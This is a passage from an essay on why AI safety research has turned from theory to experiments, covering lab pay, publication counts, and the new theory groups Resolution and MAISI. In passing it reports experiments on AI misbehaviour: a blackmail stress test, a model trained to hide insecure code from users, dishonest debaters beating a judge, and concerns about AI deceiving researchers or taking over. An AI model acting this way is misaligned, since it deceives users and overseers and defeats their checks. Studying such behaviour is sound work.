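The citation figures suggest that labs could influence researchers they don't employ. Across all generative AI research, the companies' papers averaged 78 citations, while the universities' papers averaged 22. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The gap may be larger, because the data don't include an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions that has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total across all its research, roughly 17,700, by almost three-quarters.

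Labs could also shape the field through their papers, apart from any jobs or grants they offer. A doctoral student looking for a topic will read widely cited papers, and if those describe experiments on frontier models, she may plan one of her own. But citations are weak evidence of this influence, because researchers may cite a lab's paper only because they use its model or training method to study a topic they had already chosen.

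The study attributes the companies' choice of topics to beliefs about existential risk as well as business incentives. It traces those beliefs to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and argues that the beliefs spread through the companies and later into universities. If that is right, lab researchers and academics who agree about what matters may have got their views from the same sources, and similarities between their papers don't show that one group led the other.

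### Topics in the labs' own safety papers

An older study comes closer to separating theory from experiments. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to a single topic. The papers came from the companies' websites or were preprints whose first author worked at one of the three.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
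|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | 3% |
| Models built to misbehave, for study | 1 | 1% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

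"Safety by design" is the category closest to theory, since it covers agent foundations, AI with mathematical guarantees and the emulation of human brains. It has two of the 80 papers. The share of conceptual work may be somewhat higher than this, because the human feedback category includes debate, which started out as theory.

Conceptual work made up 3% of the labs' papers, which is close to the share of theorists outside the labs, between 2.3% and 6.6%. The comparison is not firm, because it sets papers against people and rests on only two conceptual papers from the labs. Even if 6.6% of the labs' research had been conceptual, a sample of 80 papers would contain two or fewer conceptual ones about one time in ten. These figures are therefore not strong evidence that labs did less theory, relative to their size, than everyone else.

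Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does well on all three. It began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend people. Safety by design does badly because the public hears little about it, regulators can't require a breakthrough, and a provably safe system may be less capable than its competitors. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting the topic unless these incentives changed, and suggested that governments and donors might have to pay for it.

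Delaney and colleagues made the same prediction about models built to misbehave, because a company might not want to publicize that its systems can deceive people. They allowed that Anthropic might continue, since its researchers had pioneered this kind of work. The prediction now looks wrong. Anthropic's fellows have since helped run the blackmail stress test, and OpenAI has advertised for researchers to do similar work. So labs can take up research that seems to go against their commercial interests, at least when it is experimental.

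The count for interactions between AI systems is zero partly because of how Delaney and colleagues searched for papers. DeepMind had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for whether AI agents cooperate, but its title contained none of their keywords. The search could have missed a theoretical paper with an unusual title in the same way.

### What the labs choose to publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) is a more recent count, covering 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model classified each item by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. The share of safety work had fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke thought Anthropic's share might have fallen only because its product teams had begun to post more.

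Commenters on a forum copy of Finke's post pointed out larger problems. Anthropic puts many of its safety results on a separate alignment blog, which he had not included. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its main AI models, which lowers its safety share. The labs also rarely publish what they learn about making frontier models more capable, so nobody can tell from a count of public work how they divide their research on those models.

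Suppose a lab does 100 projects, 20 on safety and 80 on capabilities. If it publishes 15 of the safety projects and 10 of the capabilities projects, safety makes up 60% of its publications but 20% of its work. Finke had expected labs to publish their successful capabilities research after about six months, but a commenter replied that they never publish most of it.

Labs also keep some of their safety research private. Delaney and colleagues give several possible reasons. Describing a safeguard may help people get around it, and a method that makes a model safer may also improve a competitor's model. Researchers may also not want to spend weeks writing a paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found a steep drop in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024 and suggests that the company may be holding work back. But output also fell at Microsoft and three of the universities,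 so secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Most of these reasons apply more to experiments on current models than to theory. A competitor gains little from a new definition of agency. The labs have less reason to withhold theoretical work, so they probably do as little of it as their papers suggest. If they are withholding experiments, theory is an even smaller share of their work than of their papers. If the three labs had published only half of their experimental safety papers and all of their theory, the two safety-by-design papers would be about 1% of the total instead of 3%.

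### Theory that never becomes a paper

Conceptual researchers outside the labs often publish on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where a long argument can appear without peer review and get replies the same day. Databases of papers leave this work out. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* includes research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but has no equivalent source for independent theorists, so it excludes their forum posts.

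Counting forum posts along with papers could greatly change the measured share of conceptual work. Suppose researchers outside the labs produce 100 papers, three of them conceptual, and 50 substantial forum posts, half of them conceptual. Conceptual work is then 3% of the papers but almost 19% of the papers and posts combined. Anyone using the higher figure would have to decide whether a post represents as much work as a paper, since some posts take months and others take an afternoon.

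*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the latest annual survey of the field, organises 800 links by research agenda. To compile it, a group of reviewers went through every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter posts. They warn that they spent only about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of the subjects.

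The review's website lists 69 papers on evaluations across five largely empirical agendas: 34 on testing for particular abilities or tendencies, 13 on how well models act on their own, 11 on models' self-knowledge, 6 on weapons of mass destruction and 5 on measuring progress towards human-level AI.

The review gives estimated FTEs for each agenda, which could provide a better count of theorists than a table of organisations, because a university researcher could appear under a theoretical agenda even if her department had no safety group. But the same person can be listed under several agendas, and names alone are a poor guide to the kind of work someone does. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes an agenda that uses simple tools and practical tests to find problems such as hidden goals. The people it names include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic,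 and the philosopher David Chalmers. It would be misleading to count Chalmers as a full-time experimenter, or to classify the agenda as philosophy because he is listed.

Someone could improve on all of these counts by reading a random sample of papers and substantial forum posts from one year. Two readers could independently classify each item as empirical or conceptual, then record where its authors worked and who paid them. A few hundred items would be enough to tell a conceptual share of 5% from one of 20%. Repeating this for several earlier years could also show whether theory outside the labs declined before or after lab pay rose.

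## What researchers and founders say about choosing experiments or theory

People who have faced the choice between experiments and theory can give their reasons, which counts of people and papers can't show. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, could probably have gone back to a lab, but in 2026 he co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that pursues theory together with experiments. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI, and within two months he was setting up an institute for theorists.

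### Why Resolution's founders stayed outside the labs

Three of Resolution's seven named founders came from UK AISI, where Irving was chief scientist. The other four came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Resolution acknowledges that joining a lab would have given its founders access to frontier models, good security and a view of how the labs train their systems.

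They stayed out of the labs partly to avoid what they call "the pull to uniformity". They believe safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They think that even a recruit who was promised the freedom to try something else would find it hard to resist urgent work on the systems that come before superintelligence. They worry about the same pull inside Resolution, and plan to give a handful of research directors wide control over topics and hiring.

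If they are right, a theorist could join a lab for the salary, intending to do theory, and be running experiments a year later because of her colleagues' priorities, even though no manager had told her to switch. A donor who matched the salary could prevent this only if the offer kept her from joining the lab.

Their other reason is that some of their research looks for obstacles to alignment, and they think outsiders can publicise such bad news more loudly. Irving later told 80,000 Hours that Resolution should publish obstacles all the time instead of saving them for a final warning. He pointed out that computer scientists celebrate proofs that a whole family of methods can't settle a famous problem.

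Labs mostly check how a model behaves in situations they can set up. Resolution wants principled reasons to expect good behaviour in situations nobody can set up beforehand, such as a superintelligent system carrying out a long task in the world. One goal is an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour under some training method falls to a tolerable level as training time and data grow. Researchers have proved such results for some simpler learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks either, but hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to those assumptions.

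Resolution was recruiting when it published these reasons, so it had an interest in making the labs look narrow. Other evidence partly supports its description, since only two of the 80 lab safety papers in the 2024 count fell in the category closest to theory. Irving says the labs used to be somewhat dismissive of theory, and that they now say they want to do it but still don't, for "various cultural and historical reasons". He hasn't worked at a lab for some years, so he may have missed changes there.

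Personal circumstances also affect where people work. Irving says he left UK AISI because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States. That explains his move to the Bay Area but not his choice of a nonprofit, since the labs have offices there too.

### What $160 million can buy

Resolution aims to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch. Its $160 million grant includes $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer but won't match the labs' equity.

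It hasn't said how long the money must last. If the guaranteed $108 million covered an average of 40 staff for three years, that would be $900,000 per person per year for pay, computing and everything else. With 60 staff, it would be $600,000.

Even without equity, higher pay could keep some theorists from leaving for labs. Suppose a lab offers $1 million, an ordinary nonprofit $200,000 and Resolution $400,000 (an invented figure). If preferences are spread evenly, as in the earlier example, the lab would attract 80 of 100 theorists from the ordinary nonprofit but only 60 from Resolution.

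When it announced the grant, Resolution said it was growing rapidly and advertising for scientists, engineers and operations staff. It doesn't appear to have published a headcount, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to its target or how many of its staff do theory. The published conditions on the extra $52 million don't specify how much of the work must be theory, so if theorists were hard to find, Resolution could presumably hire more experimenters and still qualify.

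A theorist who moves to Resolution from another theory group does not add to the number of theorists in the field. Suppose Resolution reaches 60 staff, of whom 30 do theory, and 20 of those 30 came from existing theory groups. Unless the old groups refill their posts, the field gains ten theorists, and counting the theorists on Resolution's staff page would overstate the gain from the grant threefold. Ten would still be a large increase on the 34 people at conceptual and mixed groups in the 2025 count.

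All seven of Resolution's named founders already worked on alignment, so its founding moved researchers within the field. UK AISI's alignment team had also been bringing new people into the field by running the Alignment Project. Irving describes the change from that work to Resolution as "pivoting more to the machines", because Resolution will rely more on AI systems to do research.

Resolution could increase the amount of theory without adding theorists if working together makes existing theorists more productive. Its founders note that if superintelligence arrives in a few years, groups that share ideas only every six months would have very few exchanges before then. Three years would allow six, while people in the same building could talk every day. It would also add to the field if it hired a theorist who was about to leave for a lab.

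Resolution may make hiring harder for other theory groups, though. It admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may add to the shortage by competing for the same people. It doesn't plan to take on researchers who need much mentoring, so newcomers who want to learn theory will have to do so elsewhere. Anthropic, by comparison, takes several cohorts of experimental fellows a year.

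Resolution's hiring should help show whether alignment theory has been short of money or short of people. If academics who had never worked on alignment quickly fill its theory posts, low pay and a lack of posts were probably holding theory back. If the theory posts stay empty while the engineering posts fill, money was not the main problem, at least at the salaries Resolution can offer. The result will be hard to apply to other nonprofits, because Resolution offers well-known leaders and plenty of computing as well as better pay.

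### Recruiting mathematicians from outside the field

Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) is a clearer test of whether money can attract new theorists, because it is recruiting people who don't yet work on alignment. Its first research semester, for up to 30 mathematics professors, begins in January 2027.

On 23 July 2026, Tsimerman announced his plan to join OpenAI's safety team. He said the best place for him to work on AI safety was inside a machine-learning lab, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. By early September he was co-founding MAISI with Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The institute will collaborate with OpenAI and other labs. Jackson writes in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that Tsimerman did this instead of taking the OpenAI post, whereas Hemmadi says he took leave from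 his university to work at OpenAI.

If Jackson's account is right, a leading theorist turned down a lab, and presumably its pay, once he had the chance to build something of his own. Coefficient Giving's quick approval of $10 million may have made this easier. But few people could get so much money that fast, so his decision is weak evidence of what an ordinary mathematician would do with a lab offer.

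Tsimerman thinks mathematicians suit the problem because nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence safe, and mathematicians are used to working without knowing the answer. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, MAISI will run much like a mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. It will skip peer review when necessary and publish lecture notes or blog posts to save time.

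If the semester lasts four months, 30 professors would contribute ten years of full-time work. During that time, they would outnumber the 12 people at purely conceptual groups in the 2025 count, though many would still be learning the subject. They would also presumably have university jobs to go back to. A professor who spends a semester on alignment gives up much less than one who resigns, so attendance alone won't show that MAISI has moved anyone into the field. A better measure would be how many still work on alignment theory a year later. If ten of the 30 did, the field would gain ten theorists for a grant about one-sixteenth the size of Resolution's.

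The organisers of the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, held in late 2025, wrote that many mathematicians want to contribute but don't have a clear way in. Daniel Murfet, now at Resolution, entered the field before the recent growth in funding. He was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne until early 2025, when he left to direct research at Timaeus, according to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*. Resolution adds that he gave up tenure to do it. His move to Timaeus added a researcher to alignment theory, but his later move to Resolution didn't, because he was already working in the field.

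Earlier programmes for mathematicians paid modestly. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* advertised a stipend of $6,000–15,000 for six weeks of work on mathematical approaches to alignment. Anthropic's fellows get about $23,000 for six weeks. A mathematician with no strong preference between theory and experiments could therefore earn more by learning to run experiments, even before comparing permanent jobs.

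AI's progress in mathematics might also push mathematicians out of their present work. Tsimerman is confident that AI will soon outperform professional mathematicians at what they currently do, and he says he is trying to direct people into AI safety. But most of his colleagues may not feel the same pressure. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, and many were optimistic about how AI would affect their own research, at least in the near future. The sample was small and informal, and the interviews were about mathematics, so they can't show how many mathematicians would switch to alignment.

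### What would happen if theory paid as well

People in the field give at least five explanations for the turn towards experiments. All of them can be partly true, but they imply different outcomes if theory posts paid as much as lab posts.

| Explanation | If theory paid as well |
|---|---|
| Labs pay more | Many experimenters would move to theory |
| Labs have the computing power and unreleased models | Experimenters would stay at labs, but theorists would have little reason to join |
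| Experiments give faster feedback | Most people would still run experiments, inside labs and outside |
| Theory has disappointed people | Some theorists would still give up, even with secure funding |
| There is little time left | People would still choose whatever they thought could help soonest |

A donor who relies on higher salaries is therefore betting mainly on the first explanation. Donors can do something about the others, for example by paying for computing or funding people who might restore confidence in theory, but not by raising everyone's salary.

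### Pay, and what people admit about it

Coefficient Giving supports higher salaries, which suggests that it thinks pay matters. Resolution argues that the huge gap in capital between labs and nonprofits has long held the field back. Neither has published evidence that a particular researcher chose experiments for the money. Both have an interest in arguing that money matters, because Coefficient Giving wants its larger grants to be worthwhile and Resolution plans to raise more funds.

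Researchers rarely name money as a motive, but Jacob Coxon did. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone, but kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. When asked why he kept them, he said "I like money, bro", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Zvi notes in the AI newsletter *AI #195* that Coxon has since pledged to donate his equity.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He gave up one company's shares while keeping another's, so either fact alone would be misleading about how much money matters to him. He also worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, so he never chose between two kinds of alignment research.

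Others may not know that money influenced them. A student might consider only lab jobs because she has heard what they pay, then choose among them by comparing projects and mentors. If asked later, she could truthfully say she picked the best project. Someone who holds a lot of lab equity also has a financial reason to believe the lab's research is the most useful, and may believe it sincerely.

In his interview, Irving made a related point about how people and AI models reason. He said that when someone asks him a question, he often reaches the answer by instinct and then gives reasons as if he had worked it out. People's accounts of their careers may be similar, including Irving's account of why he stayed outside the labs.

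Survey designers could reduce the problem by asking about specific offers instead of motives. No published survey seems to have asked alignment researchers which offers they turned down. Survey designers could also describe two jobs that differ only in subject and ask for the lowest salary at which someone would accept each, as Sauermann and Roach did with life scientists. If most lab experimenters wanted little or no extra pay to do experiments instead of theory, higher pay for theorists could bring many of them back to theory. Those who would take less money to keep running experiments probably chose that work for its own sake.

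### Computing and access to models

Tsimerman originally joined OpenAI because he thought a lab was the best place for his work, which is the usual argument for working at one. The argument is most convincing for research that depends on a lab's own models or training methods. But he didn't need to be an employee to do mathematics, and MAISI plans to work with labs from outside.

The advantage also varies between experiments. Irving said he was interested in *personas*, the clusters of related traits that models learn from human writing. His interviewer suggested that labs could study them more easily, but Irving answered that some of the important papers had used small, openly available models. In one example, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to praise dictators. A nonprofit could run that experiment, though it couldn't check whether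 the same thing happens in a lab's unreleased model.

Access to frontier models may become more important as labs keep their best models private for longer. Resolution expects that outsiders may need strong security before a lab will share such a model, and that a lab may sometimes be unable to share one because others also have a say in the decision. Limited access would affect theory work too, since Resolution plans to use frontier models to prove theorems. A lab could still refuse to share a model with a wealthy nonprofit that had paid for good security.

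### Experiments that give quick answers

Irving attributes the labs' neglect of theory mainly to their success with experiments. Researchers have learned from decades of machine learning that trying things works, and each good result, a "dopamine hit" in his words, encourages them to run another experiment. On this account, a lab researcher would keep running experiments even if a theory institute offered her the same salary, because she expects to learn more that way.

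People with this expectation may also be more likely to stay at labs. When Irving and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, both worked at OpenAI in about 2018, Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving doubted it. He thinks labs may gradually lose people who share his doubts and keep those who believe experiments on today's models show how later ones will behave. This selection effect could make lab research more uniform even if no one changed their mind.

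Irving's doubts come partly from training models himself. In about 2022, his team at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow, mostly to answer factual questions, and it learned fairly well to avoid racist statements. When the team later taught it to write poetry, it stayed polite on factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer objected that a more capable model would apply the same rule to both. Irving agreed that models may generalise better as they improve, but thought it unwise to rely on this.

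Experiments have also exposed problems that theorists missed. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters sometimes won by making an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater might suspect an error but couldn't point to it, so the judge had no reason to reject the argument. Barnes and her colleagues had fixed several other flaws in the method, but they didn't find a fix for this one.

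Theorists can now describe the problem in a simple mathematical model, but Irving says nobody has a good solution. He expects that other methods in which AI systems supervise each other could fail in the same way once people can no longer check the answers. The example supports Resolution's plan to combine theory and experiments. It also suggests that experimenters aren't simply short-sighted to prefer quick results, since a quick experiment found a flaw that years of argument might have missed.

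### Lost confidence in theory

MIRI's decision to stop its theoretical research in 2024 is the clearest case of theorists giving up for reasons other than pay. Matching the labs' salaries would probably not have changed the decision, because the people who made it no longer expected the research to succeed in time.

MIRI's change of course may also have influenced others. Funders with doubts about theory and students choosing what to study could reasonably take notice when theory's best-known advocates gave it up. But MIRI's experience is much better evidence about its own approach than about theory in general. Irving argues that the field has tried only a couple of approaches, and with little effort. He thinks mathematicians might find better definitions quite quickly, because nobody has worked on theories of personas for more than a year or two.

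Irving doesn't claim that any one approach will work. Resolution began with six areas: learning theory, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations, philosophy, and *scalable oversight*, which covers methods such as debate for supervising systems more capable than people. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 47%. The real chance is probably lower, since the same obstacle could block several. Someone who thought each had only a 1% chance would calculate about a 6% chance of at least one success, and might prefer MIRI's decision.

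Better pay could still help indirectly, because others may regain confidence in theory if MAISI and Resolution attract able newcomers who make visible progress. But if the two spend $170 million and find little, donors will have more reason to doubt theory than they did in 2025.

### Short timelines

Many people in the field now expect very capable AI within a few years, which makes slow research look like a poor choice. Zvi writes in *AI #194* that many shortened their forecasts after METR reported on how quickly AI research is accelerating. The theorist Paul Christiano said there was a "material risk" of AI taking over within six to twelve months.

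Coefficient Giving cites short timelines as a reason to act faster. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking writes that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more than money in two years. The foundation also has a team working out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years.

Short timelines don't always lead people to choose experiments. They mostly strengthen whatever view of theory someone already holds. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years, but he still chose theory. MIRI had concluded that its theory wouldn't be ready in time. They disagree about how long useful theory takes, and Irving's optimism depends on the mathematics being fairly shallow. If it required decades of deep theory, he says, the prospects would be "very rough".

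Expectations about when superintelligence will arrive also change what a lab's offer is worth to someone. A person who expects it in two years may care little about shares that vest over four, since half would vest after it had changed everything. Others may want to earn as much as possible before then.

### Advice about joining labs

Irving thinks many safety researchers at labs should leave and join governments. He thinks labs already have so many that one more adds less there than in a government or nonprofit. He suspects that people overrate their own projects, and that a lab would partly make up for the loss of any one researcher. But he says it would probably be bad if all the safety researchers at labs left at once.

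Other critics object to lab work altogether, arguing that companies use alignment research to improve their next products and that having a safety team helps them justify building more powerful models. People who recommend lab jobs point to the labs' models, computing power and skilled colleagues. They also say labs are a good place to learn, though anyone a lab would hire as a researcher can probably already do good work elsewhere.

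Coxon, who left Anthropic, told an audience at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back to a lab.

None of this advice would necessarily produce more theory. If 30 experimenters left the labs to run evaluations at UK AISI, the labs' share of the field would fall, but the balance between experiments and theory would stay the same. Irving's other advice, to pitch Resolution a theoretical approach it has missed, would do more to shift the balance toward theory if people from outside the field took it.

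### If AI does more of the research

Resolution is betting that AI will speed up theory more than experiments, and its founders like to say that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can train a model to find proofs and know when it has succeeded. An alignment experiment is harder to judge, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave badly once it is more capable.

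The hard part is deciding what to prove. A model might correctly prove a theorem from a definition of honesty that misses what people care about, and the proof would be falsely reassuring. Resolution therefore wants experienced researchers to choose the definitions while AI systems look for proofs and counterexamples. Its founders aren't confident that this will work in time, even if the AI systems aren't deceiving them.

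Automation may help experimenters just as much. Resolution itself says that coding agents have made automated experiments feasible since late 2025, and Anthropic automated some empirical alignment work in a study published in August 2026. AI systems may still have trouble with both kinds of alignment research. Zvi reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

Automation could change the value of a job offer even if salaries stayed the same. Suppose a theorist at a nonprofit would give up $100,000 in pay for each extra result, and AI lets her finish five results a year instead of one. The nonprofit's offer is now worth $400,000 a year more to her, which could cancel much of a lab's advantage. But suppose an unreleased model also lets an experimenter at a lab finish ten more experiments a year. If he values each one at $100,000, the lab's offer is worth $1 million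 a year more to him.

Theory may also become more expensive to fund. The estimate that a theorist costs a donor $200,000 a year was based on the assumption that she needs little computing. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from successful automation, which will use a lot of computing, and it hopes to raise at least ten times its initial funding if its early work succeeds. A donor might then pay as much for a theorist's AI tools as for her salary.

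If AI systems can run experiments, labs may need fewer people to run them. In the earlier example, a student trained in experiments because she had a 90% chance of a lab job. If that chance fell below about 67% while her prospects in theory stayed the same, she would do better to train in theory, even if no employer changed its pay.
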